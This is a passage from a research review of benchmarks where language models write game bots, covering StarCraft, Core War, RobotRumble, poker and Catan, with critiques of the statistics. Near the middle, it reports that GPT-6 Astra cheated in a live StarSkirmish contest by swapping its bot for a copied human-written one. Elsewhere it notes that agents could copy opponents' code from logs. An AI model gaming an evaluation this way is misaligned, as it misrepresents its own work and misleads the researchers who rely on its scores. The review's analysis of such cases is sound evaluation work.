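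Changing the rules helps control for recall by making it harder for an agent to succeed that way. It does not separate adaptation from debugging, since an agent with a poor first bot may improve just because it has now implemented the new rules correctly.

### Winning after a loss

Even bots that never changed could have low win rates after a loss, because a loss is a sign of a hard matchup. Yang and colleagues take the low rates they found as a failure to adapt, and they describe no correction for matchup difficulty.

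A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose an agent's chance $p$ of winning a round stays the same throughout a tournament but differs between tournaments, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its chance of losing one round and winning the next is the average of $p(1-p)$, which is $\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2$. Dividing by the overall chance of a loss, $1-\mu$, gives

$$P(\text{win after a loss}) = \mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}.$$

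With $\mu=0.71$, the value for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between tournaments is enough to reduce the win rate after a loss to one third. For o3, a standard deviation of 37 points would produce the observed 26%. Such large differences are plausible because most tournaments were lopsided.

After five losses in a row, the win rate was below 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and below 10% for every other model. Hard matchups could also explain this, because a long losing streak is a stronger sign of a hard matchup than a single loss is.

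This does not show that the agents adapted. An agent that never finds an effective counter to its rival's strategy will also have a nearly constant, low chance of winning. A low win rate after a loss could mean that the agent responded poorly to losing or that its rival was better all along.

A fairer comparison would stay within one matchup, meaning the same two models in the same game, and preferably within one tournament. If an agent wins $k$ of 15 rounds and the order is random, the expected number of losses followed directly by a win is

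$$\frac{k(15-k)}{15}.$$

For an agent with five wins, this is about 3.3. If agents consistently had fewer such recoveries than expected, matchup difficulty alone could not explain it. But the order of the results would still matter, because an agent that loses ten rounds, finds a counter and wins the last five has only one recovery even though it adapted successfully.

Replaying saved bots could settle whether agents adapt to their opponents. Researchers could take the opponent's bot from a round that the agent lost and play it against the agent's old bot and its revised one. If the old bot wins 30% of games and the new one 60%, the revision has improved the agent's play against that bot. The agent may still lose the next round because its rival has improved too, and in the published win rates the successful revision would then look like a failure to recover. Playing both versions against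 bots from other tournaments would show whether the improvement was specific to that rival. The bots should be available, since Rahmani and colleagues built RevengeBench from about 15,000 bot files from CodeClash tournaments.

### Six programs at once

The frequent changes of winner in CodeClash's six-player Core War tournaments don't necessarily mean that agents kept finding ways to beat the latest winner. An agent can also take first place by chance or because a rival changed its code. For example, if one agent replaces a program that bombs memory with one that copies itself, another agent's unchanged scanner may take first place because it now has another copier to beat.

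Rerunning the same six programs without edits would show how often the winner changes by chance. Researchers could then rerun the round with the new winner's previous program and the other five unchanged. If the previous program also wins, the agent's latest edit did not put it in first place. If it loses, the edit mattered, but it may have fixed a bug or improved the program against everyone rather than adapted it to these opponents.

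## How model-written programs fare against human-written ones

People have written bots for these games for years, and many have published their code, so researchers have many fixed opponents to test models against. Because these bots don't change, win rates against them are comparable across generations of models, while Elo ratings fitted to separate groups of models are not. A large set of human-written bots also contains many people's ideas, so a model cannot beat them all by learning how one program plays, as it might with yare.io's reference bot.

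A human-written program is a fixed standard only if researchers freeze a particular version. Steamhammer, for example, is a StarCraft bot descended from a program that a University of Alberta team started in 2010, and its developer prepared version 6.2.4 for the 2026 AIIDE contest. A win rate against it means little without the version number.

### CodeClash's human opponents

Yang and colleagues' first comparison in CodeClash (November 2025) used a single human-written bot, gigachad, which was the top open-source program on RobotRumble's public leaderboard on 31 October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of their models at RobotRumble, revised its bot over 15 rounds of 250 games each, while gigachad stayed the same. In ten such tournaments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won none of the 150 rounds and none of the 37,500 games.

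In the paper's abstract, Yang and colleagues generalize this result to "top models lose every round against expert human programmers". The experiment covered one model, one human bot and one game, and they acknowledge in the main text that the sample is limited. They could not easily repeat it with the other games because those had no leaderboard or too few ranked programs with public code.

Such a strong opponent also made it hard for the agent to learn. A much better bot would still have lost every game, so the agent couldn't tell from the win rate whether a change had helped. It could have counted its surviving robots in the logs instead, but it would have had to think of that itself.

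Yang and colleagues later built a ladder of human programs, which gives an agent opponents closer to its own level. They collected 58 bots from the RobotRumble leaderboard and 264 programs from an online Core War directory. They played every program against every other in the same game and ranked each game's programs by Elo, from weakest to strongest, so a score of 57 out of 58 in RobotRumble means the model beat the second-strongest human bot.

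The model starts with the code of the weakest human program and plays seven rounds against each opponent, revising its code before every round. If it does well enough, it moves up to the next opponent and keeps its codebase. Otherwise the run ends, and its score is the rank of the strongest opponent the model has beaten. Each model makes five runs and is scored on the best one.

The paper gives two versions of the rule for moving up. Both require the model to win the last round. The main text also requires a majority of the seven rounds, while the appendix requires more than $\lfloor 7/3 \rfloor$, which means at least three. The appendix calls its rule stricter than a majority, but it is looser. If a model wins each round independently with probability $p$, its chance of moving up under the appendix rule is

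$$p\left[1-(1-p)^6-6p(1-p)^5\right].$$

A model evenly matched with its opponent moves up 45% of the time, and one that wins only 30% of rounds still moves up 17% of the time. Luck could therefore raise the best of five runs by a place or two, but it could not get a weak model past 50 opponents.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro climbed both ladders in a test of whether the scaffold matters. With the usual scaffold, they reached 43, 54 and 57 in RobotRumble, and 205, 233 and 260 in Core War. These scores don't necessarily contradict the result against gigachad, because none of the three models beat the top RobotRumble bot, which may well have been gigachad. A model also has much more time to improve on the ladder, with about 400 edit phases by the time it has beaten 57 opponents, compared with 15 in a normal tournament.

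The Core War scores need more caution because that game's logs may reveal the human opponents' code, which an agent could copy. An exact copy would win only about half its rounds, too few to climb 260 places, but an agent could copy a program and then improve it.

In the scaffold test, the models made three runs on each ladder with mini-SWE-agent and three with the richer scaffold, SWE-agent. Four of the six best scores were the same with both scaffolds, one was one place higher with SWE-agent, and one was two places higher. The models rarely used SWE-agent's extra navigation tools, probably because the codebases were small enough to search from the command line. The test therefore gives little evidence about scaffolds for larger programs.

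The identical scores are surprising on a ladder with 264 places. If chance decided where a run ended, two sets of runs would rarely stop at the same opponent. Some human programs may stop a particular model every time, perhaps because beating them takes a kind of program the model cannot write. In that case, the score depends partly on where those programs rank.

### One hour to write a StarCraft bot

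The most recent large comparison is StarSkirmish, in which models write bots for StarCraft: Brood War. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reported results for nine models on 15 October. Each model had one hour to write a bot in C++. Every game is between two bots playing as the Protoss, one of the game's three factions, on one of three two-player maps. A bot wins by destroying all of its opponent's buildings. If the game reaches the 60-minute limit, the winner is the bot that has destroyed more, by the game's own scoring.

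The agent starts with a simple bot that only gathers resources. It also receives the source code of three demonstration bots, a library that simulates combat and another that analyses maps. During the hour, it can compile its bot, play practice games and read summaries, transcripts and its bot's log. The scaffold collects whatever is in the folder when time runs out, so an agent that is halfway through a change may end up with a broken bot.

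The practice opponents are the same 13 bots used for scoring, which are the three demonstration bots and ten competitive human-written ones. Each model makes five runs, and each finished bot plays every opponent 18 times, for a total of 1,170 scored games per model. The model's score is its percentage of wins. The models' bots do not play each other, so McPheeters can test a new model without rerunning the old ones.

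GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost just over a tenth as much per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39. The remaining models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Wonder Full.

The score includes games against the three demonstration bots, so it can differ from a model's win rate against the ten competitive human bots. A bot that always beat the demonstration bots and lost every other game would score 23. Claude Fable 5.1's bots scored 37. If they won all their games against the demonstration bots, they won about 18% of their games against the other ten. If they lost some games against the demonstration bots, their win rate against the other ten was higher.

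The best human-written bots were still far ahead. GPT-6 Astra won only about 19 of its 270 games (7%) against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. McPheeters concludes that the benchmark shows no sign of saturating.

GPT-6 Astra may still be able to write a strong StarCraft bot, since it had only one hour to write its bots, while strong human bots often develop over years. McPheeters names the time limit as one reason for the gap and had already planned versions with much longer runs. But the conditions also helped the models in some ways, because their bots had to handle only three maps and one opposing faction. Real tournaments between human-written bots are considerably harder.

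The result also depends on the game and on which human programs the researchers choose. In AAArena, for example, GLM-5.3's Pacman bots ranked near the top among the human-written programs. However, AAArena let the agent keep the best of its 16 evaluations, while StarSkirmish scores the bot that exists at the end of the hour.

### Practice against strong opponents

McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely or never played them. The exception was Claude Fable 5.1, which practised almost entirely against weaker bots but scored about the same as Gemini 4 Argon.

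Practice against strong bots may well help, since it reveals weaknesses that don't show in easy wins. But a better programmer also gets a working bot sooner, which leaves more of the hour for games against strong opponents, so the pattern could appear even if the practice had no effect. With only nine models, the strongest of several possible predictors may also look better than it is. A direct test would have the same model practise against strong bots in half its runs and only against weak ones in the other half.

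Even if such practice helps, it may not produce a generally better bot. The seven strongest practice opponents account for more than half of the scored games, so an agent that finds a trick against one of them will gain points even if the trick works against no other opponent. Scoring the bots against human-written programs that the agents never see during practice would show how much of the improvement carries over to new opponents.

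### How reliable the ranking is

Runs of the same model often had different results. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst runs were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for GPT-6 Astra and 8 for Claude Opus 5.5. A spread of 18 points over five runs typically means a standard deviation of about 8 points, so Argon's average is uncertain by about 3.5 points. That is more than the gap between third and fifth place, and McPheeters describes those three models as effectively tied.

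The ranking also applies to models in particular scaffolds. In the September version, which McPheeters (2026) described in *StarSkirmish Bench*, all ten models used the same scaffold. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were then effectively tied for first place. In October, each model ran in its own company's coding tool, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and GPT-6 Astra had a clear lead. Several other things changed at the same time:

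| | v0.1, September 2026 | v0.2, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 9 |
| Scaffold | The same for all models | Each company's own |
| Reasoning effort | High | Maximum, except high for Gemini 4 Argon |
| Scored opponents | 9 competitive human bots, 3 demonstration bots and the other models' bots | 10 competitive human bots and 3 demonstration bots |
| Score | Expected win rate from Elo, scaled so that Stardust scores 100 | Actual win rate |

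GPT-6 Astra may have pulled ahead because the Codex scaffold suits it, because it benefits more from extra reasoning, or because its bots do better against human bots than against other models' bots. Running both models in both scaffolds, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the scaffold matters. CodeClash found that scaffolds hardly matter, but its agents worked on much smaller programs, so that finding may not hold here.

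The September scores correlated strongly with four public coding benchmarks, but some of those correlations had weakened by October. McPheeters reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. GPT-6 Astra tied for fourth among the nine models on that index. The correlation with Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, had also weakened. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full were near the top of that benchmark but near the bottom of StarSkirmish. StarSkirmish still correlated with two less prominent tests, Vals IOI, which uses olympiad programming problems in C++, and WeirdML, which uses unusual machine-learning tasks.

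One explanation McPheeters suggests is that companies tune their models for the best-known benchmarks, so those scores no longer reflect ability on unfamiliar tasks. That is possible, but nine models are too few to show it, since a correlation of 0.26 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.8. WeirdML covered only seven of the models. The mix of models and the scaffolds had also changed since September, which could have altered the correlations without any tuning.

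A public human bot can also stop being a fair opponent if an agent obtains its code. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra replaced its own bot with a human-made one during a live StarSkirmish contest in early October. The Chinese technology site IT之家 identified the replacement as Stardust, which Bruce Nielsen wrote in 2020 (*直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包*, 2026). McPheeters removed the copied code and let the model continue, and said a few hours later that its repaired bot could beat top competitors.

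The agents in the October benchmark had no internet access, so they could not have downloaded Stardust, but a model could still have been trained on its code. GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of the time against the three best human bots, so it does not seem to have reproduced a complete copy of any of them.

### Contests that people also enter

Agents and people sometimes enter the same contest. LLaMEA, a system that uses a language model to evolve programs, produced a bot called GalacticArmada for Planet Wars, a game in which bots send ships to capture planets. The bot came third at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Games, behind TeamTitansV3 and NanaBoshi (planet-wars-rts, *IEEE CoG 2025 Results*, 2025). The organisers randomly varied the number of planets, their growth rates and the speed of the ships, so a bot could not win by suiting only one map.

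Simon Lucas, who organises the Planet Wars contest, wrote in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026* in June 2026 that systems that evolve programs with language models had not yet achieved great results in it. He wrote that human ingenuity and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards during play, had done best. TeamTitansV3, which won that year's contest at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, combined hand-chosen rules with simulations of each possible action's outcome. However, few systems that evolve programs with language models may have competed, since Lucas was asking for more of them to enter.

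The *MicroRTS LLM Competition* at IEEE WCCI (2026) scores language models against six frozen programs in MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game made for research. The opponents range from RandomBiased, which acts largely at random, through three programs that use simple rush attacks, to the stronger Tiamat and CoacAI. Entries play on an 8-by-8 and a 16-by-16 map and receive a score from 0 to 100 on each. The competition does not seem to have published an account of its results.

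Even beating CoacAI would not make a model as strong as the best MicroRTS programs. CoacAI won the MicroRTS competition in 2020, but other programs have won since, according to *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026). RAISocketAI, the 2023 winner, learned to play by reinforcement learning.

None of these game contests controls for the time people spent on their programs. A contest in July 2025 did, though the task was an optimisation problem without an opponent. Programmers and an OpenAI system had ten hours to find short paths for a robot on a 30-by-30 grid. According to 3dtested, Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI engineer, overtook the company's system near the end and won. The result is well over a year old, so it is little evidence about current models. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for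 StarCraft by giving human programmers the same starting bot, practice games and one-hour limit as the models.

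## Algorithms that evolve programs against past opponents

GalacticArmada, the bot that finished third in the 2025 Planet Wars contest, came from a system that evolves programs. In such a system, ordinary software, called the outer algorithm, chooses the opponents, runs the games, and keeps or discards each new program according to its score. It calls the language model only to propose code. A CodeClash agent, by contrast, reads the logs, chooses its own edits, and decides when its bot is ready.

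The model therefore doesn't have to take notes, test its work or decide when to stop. A bad edit does little harm, because the outer algorithm can discard it and keep the old program. Researchers can also vary which past opponents a new program plays and measure how much that choice matters.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that evolves Core War programs against past opponents. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in evolutionary biology, that species have to keep adapting just to hold their place because their competitors adapt too.

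The programs share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, as in the original Core War. The simulator does not separate code from data, so any program can read, overwrite or execute any cell. A common attack is to copy DAT instructions into cells that a rival may be about to execute. A DAT ends any process that executes it. A program can protect itself by starting more processes, since it stays alive as long as one of them is running.

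A run begins with one program, $w_0$. In round 1, the algorithm searches for a program $w_1$ that does well against $w_0$. In round 2, it searches for a $w_2$ that does well when sharing one memory with both $w_0$ and $w_1$, and so on. The earlier programs never change.

The score rewards both survival and killing. In a battle among $N$ programs that lasts $T$ steps, the surviving programs share $N/T$ points at every step. If $A_i(\tau)$ is 1 while program $i$ is alive and 0 afterwards, its score is

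$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A_i(\tau)}{\sum_j A_j(\tau)}.$$

If one of two programs dies after 20,000 steps of an 80,000-step battle, it scores 0.25 and the survivor scores 1.75. If both survive, each scores 1. Starting positions are random, so Kumar and colleagues averaged each result over 20 battles.

Within a round, the search uses a method called MAP-Elites. A small change to a Core War program can alter its results drastically, so a search that keeps only the best program so far easily gets stuck. MAP-Elites instead keeps an archive of different kinds of program, arranged in a grid, and repeats four steps:

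1. The algorithm picks a program at random from the archive.
2. GPT-4.1 mini receives the program, a short manual for the Redcode language and an instruction to change the program in ways that might improve it.
3. The simulator runs the new program against the round's opponents. It records the score, the number of processes the program started and how much of the memory it covered.
4. The number of processes and the memory coverage determine the program's cell in the grid. The new program takes the cell if it is empty or if its occupant has a lower score.

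A weak but unusual program can therefore survive and later become the basis for a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search produced worse programs, especially in later rounds. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) studied an earlier system, *Foundation Model Self-Play*, in which models write competing programs. They also found that the most promising variant kept a diverse set of good programs.

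GPT-4.1 mini's prompt includes neither the opponents nor the results of the battles. The model's training on code makes some edits more likely to work, but only the selection in step 4 fits the program to its opponents. *DEI* (2026), a later system with similar Core War settings, also includes the program's score in the prompt.

### How general the programs became

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs, with 1,000 search iterations per opponent. Without any search, a program by GPT-4.1 mini beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average. A set of eight such programs beat 22.1%, counting an opponent as beaten if any of the eight beat it. The evolved programs together beat 89.1%, and beat or tied with 96.3%. But a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, so most did well against the opponent they were evolved to beat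 but poorly against the rest.

The rise from 22.1% to 89.1% does not isolate the benefit of evolution, because the evolved set had up to 294 programs and took about 294,000 iterations, while the other set took eight attempts. A fairer comparison would let the model write 1,000 unrelated programs for each opponent and keep the best.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the full system from 96 human-written starting programs and varied the history length $K$, the number of past winners that each new program had to face. They measured a program's generality as the share of 317 human-written programs that it beat or tied with one on one. Average generality rose over the rounds for every history length, even when each program faced only its immediate predecessor. One program, which the paper presents as an example of strong performance, beat 80.13% of the human-written programs and beat or tied with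 84.54%.

These later programs had advantages besides more varied opponents. Each round continued from the earlier winners, so a late program had many more iterations of search behind it than one from the single-round experiment. The paper's definition of earlier winners includes $w_0$, the human-written starting program, so a strong late program may also descend from human code, whereas the single-round experiment did not start its search from human programs. A run with the same starting program and number of iterations, but against one fixed opponent, would show how much the changing opponents contributed. The paper does not seem to include such a run.

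A longer history coincided with less cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three programs in which each beat one of the others, and found 77% fewer with $K=10$ than with $K=1$. Some of this drop could come from ties, since a tie between any two of the three programs rules out a cycle. Knowing how many decisive results each history length produced would help show whether it did.

Over the rounds, programs from different runs also came to behave more alike, while their source code remained about as varied. Kumar and colleagues described a program's behaviour by its scores against each of the human programs, and its source code by an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates from text. The embeddings captured something about how the programs played, since a simple linear model could use them to explain 44% of the variation in generality.

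Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which mammals and insects evolved eyes independently. But the effect was weak. It appeared only in statistics over many runs, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The runs were also less independent than animal lineages, because they all used the same prompts and the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model may have kept producing the same few ideas in different code. Repeating the experiment with several other models could test this.

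### Best responses and exploitability

Digital Red Queen puts all its stored opponents into one battle. Game theory offers a more precise way to choose what a new program should beat.

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent. The opponent can also be a mixture, which picks one of several strategies at random before each game. If the mixture $\sigma$ picks strategy $\pi_k$ with probability $\sigma_k$, and $u(\pi, \pi_k)$ is the average payoff of $\pi$ against $\pi_k$, a best response is

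$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_k \sigma_k\, u(\pi, \pi_k).$$

Exploitability measures how much a best response can win. Take a game in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. The exploitability of $\sigma$ is then

$$e(\sigma) = \max_{\pi} \sum_k \sigma_k\, u(\pi, \pi_k).$$

If it is zero, no opponent can expect to win against $\sigma$, and two players who both use $\sigma$ are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds up what both players could gain, which doubles the figure in such a game.

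Unlike a win rate, exploitability depends on a bot's worst possible opponent, which may be one that nobody has written yet. A bot could beat all 317 human-written Core War programs and still be highly exploitable.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general loop for building a population of strategies, called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An oracle here is any method that finds a best response, and theirs trained a neural network by reinforcement learning. Each iteration has three steps:

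1. Play the existing strategies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to calculate a mixture over the existing strategies, often a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to them.
3. Find a best response to that mixture and add it to the population.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and the population contains only rock and paper. The payoff table is:

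| | Against rock | Against paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 |

With only these two options, both players should always choose paper, so the equilibrium mixture gives paper a weight of 1. Against that mixture, rock scores −1, paper 0 and scissors +1. Scissors is the best response, so the mixture's exploitability is 1 and the algorithm adds scissors to the population. With all three strategies in the payoff table, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third. Every response to this mixture scores zero, so the loop can stop.

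An algorithm that responded only to the newest strategy would keep adding rock, paper and scissors in turn and never finish. An algorithm that weighted every past strategy equally would work more slowly. Against half rock and half paper, paper scores 0.5 on average and scissors scores 0, so the algorithm would add a second copy of paper before it added scissors.

In a finite two-player game, this loop is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium if it computes exact best responses and equilibrium mixtures. But it may have to add every strategy in the game first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Exploitability can also rise from one iteration to the next, as Bighashdel and colleagues note, so stopping early may leave a worse mixture than the previous iteration's.

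### Models that write the best response

An oracle can be any method that finds a best response, so a language model can replace reinforcement learning and write the new strategy as code. Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues demonstrated this with checkers in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (IJCAI 2025).

The system began with three bots written by a model. It ran 1,000 games between each pair and calculated an approximate equilibrium from the results. It then wrote a "Mixture Bot", which picks one of the existing bots at random before each game, using the equilibrium probabilities. The system gave the model, CodeLlama-7b, the Mixture Bot's full code and asked it several times to write a bot that beats it. It tested each candidate in 1,000 games and added the best one to the population.

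After five rounds, the three original bots made up 3/8 of the population but had only about 1/4 of the equilibrium's weight, averaged over 20 runs. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that the newer bots were stronger, but the evidence is weak. An equilibrium often gives almost all its weight to the best bot. If that happened in most runs, the average would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, nearly as large as the 12.5-point gap between 3/8 and 1/4. The newer bots may also have been better just because each was the best of several attempts. Bachrach and colleagues did not measure exploitability, test the bots against outside opponents, or try the method without the opponents' code.

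*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, March 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, comparing three oracles that used Gemini 2.5 Pro over 20 iterations. The first, ZeroShot, accepts the model's first attempt. The second, LinearRefinement, tests the new bot against the mixture and, if it loses, reports the result to the model and asks for a better version, up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve to search among many variants of the code.

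One of their two games was repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which two bots play 1,000 throws. Choosing at random is safe, but it cannot take advantage of a predictable opponent. Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixtures against 43 bots that people had written for past competitions. The table gives the average throws won minus throws lost, and the largest average net loss to any one bot.

| Method | Average net wins | Largest net loss |
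|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| LinearRefinement, with code of the top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| LinearRefinement, with descriptions | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| ZeroShot, with descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, choosing every throw itself | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |

Model-written code did far better than standard PSRO, but that baseline is easy to beat, because a random bot would score about zero in both columns. Contextual regret minimisation, an older learning method that also trains by self-play, did better on both measures than every version of Code-Space Response Oracles in the table. AlphaEvolve and LinearRefinement with descriptions are too close to rank, because their largest losses have uncertainties of 20.3 and 12.4.

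The code is at least readable. The bot with the best average result used 32 methods to predict the opponent's next throw. It weighted each method's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a method with twice the score of another had 32 times the weight. One method guessed how the opponent was predicting the bot's own throws. Strong rock-paper-scissors bots have long used similar ideas, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model had probably learned some of them from its training data.

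The other game was Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with a six-card deck, played for 100 hands. The opponents were a bot that always calls, a bot that folds whenever it can, and a near-equilibrium strategy calculated by the CFR+ algorithm.

| Method | Average return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| LinearRefinement | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| ZeroShot | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |
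| CFR+ | 39.8 | 0.0 |

AlphaEvolve had a higher average than CFR+ because it won much more from the bot that always calls. Its code estimated how often the opponent would fold and stopped bluffing when that estimate was close to zero.

Hennes and colleagues use the largest loss as an approximate measure of exploitability, but it is only a lower bound because an opponent outside the test group could win more. In Leduc, the bound may be very loose because the largest losses always came against CFR+, which plays a fixed equilibrium strategy and does not adapt to exploit its opponent. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy but loses every throw to paper. AlphaEvolve's loss of 4.4 therefore doesn't show that its strategy is close to an equilibrium. A stricter test would freeze the final mixture and run a long new search for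 a program that beats it.

### Whether the opponents' source code helped

Information about the opponents helped a great deal in rock-paper-scissors. Without it, ZeroShot's average result was barely worse, but its largest net loss averaged 614.2 throws. The bot still played well against most opponents but had a severe weakness against at least one.

It mattered much less whether the information was source code or a plain-language description that a model had written from that code. Hennes and colleagues also varied how many opponents the prompt covered. The table shows the largest net loss for each combination, so lower is better.

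| Oracle | Opponents in the prompt | Source code | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroShot | No filter | 220.9 | 66.7 |
| ZeroShot | Top five by weight | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| ZeroShot | Those above a minimum weight | 109.5 | 111.0 |
| LinearRefinement | No filter | 83.2 | 31.6 |
| LinearRefinement | Top five by weight | 37.7 | 185.2 |
| LinearRefinement | Those above a minimum weight | 183.2 | 137.0 |

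Descriptions did better than source code in four of the six comparisons and worse in two, but two of the differences are tiny and some averages have uncertainties of more than 90 throws. Hennes and colleagues suggest that code is more useful when the model can refine its bot. The best result with code supports this, but descriptions did better in the other two comparisons with refinement.

They also did not test refinement without any information about the opponents. Without that information, the test results might have supplied most of what the code provides, as they may have for GPT-5 in RevengeBench.

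### What a population buys and costs

Keeping old opponents prevents a program from succeeding by beating only the latest one. If version 3 beats version 2 but loses to version 1, an algorithm that has kept version 1 can detect the loss and search for a better program. The same approach can work when the opponents are game levels instead of players. In *COvolve* (2026), a model writes both the programs and the levels that test them, and the algorithm calculates the mixture of programs that does best on its worst level.

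Adding past champions to the pool of opponents may also help programs beat opponents they did not face during the search. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for a three-against-three game of capture the flag in *Beyond Static Evaluation*. Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the pool. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, its programs won 61.7% of games against five unseen opponents. Programs from ShinkaEvolve, which kept a fixed pool, won 34.2%, although they did slightly better against the opponents used in the search (78.0% to 74.3%).

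FAMOU also retested its best candidates over more games and gave extra weight to the opponents they did worst against, so the new champions in the pool may not explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues removed only the champions in a single run with Gemini-2.5-Flash, and a score that combines wins and margins fell from 0.521 to 0.450. The full system's score had a standard deviation of 0.108 across three runs with the same model, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

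The number of games needed rises quickly with the size of the population, because a payoff table for $k$ bots needs results for $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. At 1,000 games per pair, as in the checkers experiment, 21 bots would need 210,000 games, not counting the tests of rejected candidates. In an $n$-player game, a full table has $k^n$ entries. Playing fewer games can make the scores useless. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.11) between scores from three games per opponent and scores from 20 to 40.

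The number of model calls depends mostly on the search for each new program. LinearRefinement needs at most 11 attempts per iteration, or 220 over 20 iterations, plus any calls to describe the opponents. The finished bot plays without the model, whereas Gemma 3 needed 1,000 calls for a single match. FAMOU's experiments took more than 30,000 calls. Digital Red Queen probably needed far more. Its 96 full runs of 20 rounds each produced 1,920 archives. At 1,000 iterations per round, that would be 1.92 million iterations for one history length.

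### Approximate best responses

PSRO's guarantee depends on the oracle. If an exact best response cannot beat the current mixture, nothing can, and the mixture is an equilibrium. But if a language model fails to write a program that beats it, there may still be one that the model did not find. Let $\hat\pi$ be the program the model wrote. Then

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, u(\hat\pi, \pi_k) \;\le\; e(\sigma),$$

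so the model's result gives only a lower bound on exploitability. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a model that never thought of scissors could propose paper again. Paper scores zero against a mixture that always plays paper, and the loop might stop there, even though the mixture's true exploitability is 1.

Bighashdel and colleagues call such a result a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, meaning that a search with the available resources found no way to beat it. The guarantee still holds with an imperfect oracle if the oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement and the loop can run as long as necessary. A language model might meet the first condition in theory, since random sampling could eventually produce almost any short program. But the chance may be so small that even 20 million iterations would make no practical difference.

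In small games, researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the best response exactly. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that calculates the mixture, and it calculates best responses exactly so that the oracle's errors don't affect the comparison between rules. This calculation is impractical for Core War, where a program in Digital Red Queen can have up to 100 instructions.

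## Agents that rewrite their own scaffold or are trained on their play

Digital Red Queen's programs improved from round to round, but the model that wrote them and the software around it stayed the same. This is also true of some systems called self-evolving agents, so it matters which part of a system changed.

### Agents that revise a Catan player

In *Agents of Change*, Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect resources, build settlements and cities, and race to ten victory points. The agents played against AlphaBeta, the strongest program that comes with the Catanatron simulator. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Mistral Large.

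Two baseline agents never changed. BaseAgent gave the model the raw game state and prompted it for a move. StructuredAgent added a human-written prompt with a clearer description of the board and some advice on strategy.

In PromptEvolver, a second agent called the Evolver reads the results of past games, can search the web, and rewrites the player's prompt. It does this ten times, and the player tries each prompt in five games on a small map. The player then uses the best prompt in ten new games on the full map.

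AgentEvolver writes a program instead of a prompt, starting from a blank template. Its Evolver coordinates four helpers. The Analyzer looks for weaknesses in the last games, the Researcher looks up Catan strategy and the simulator's code, the Strategizer suggests plans, and the Coder edits the program. Each of the ten versions plays ten games.

The table gives the average victory points per game.

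| Agent | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaseAgent | 3.60 | 3.70 | 3.60 |
| StructuredAgent | 3.80 | 4.10 | 2.50 |
| PromptEvolver | 4.40 | 7.20 | 3.70 |
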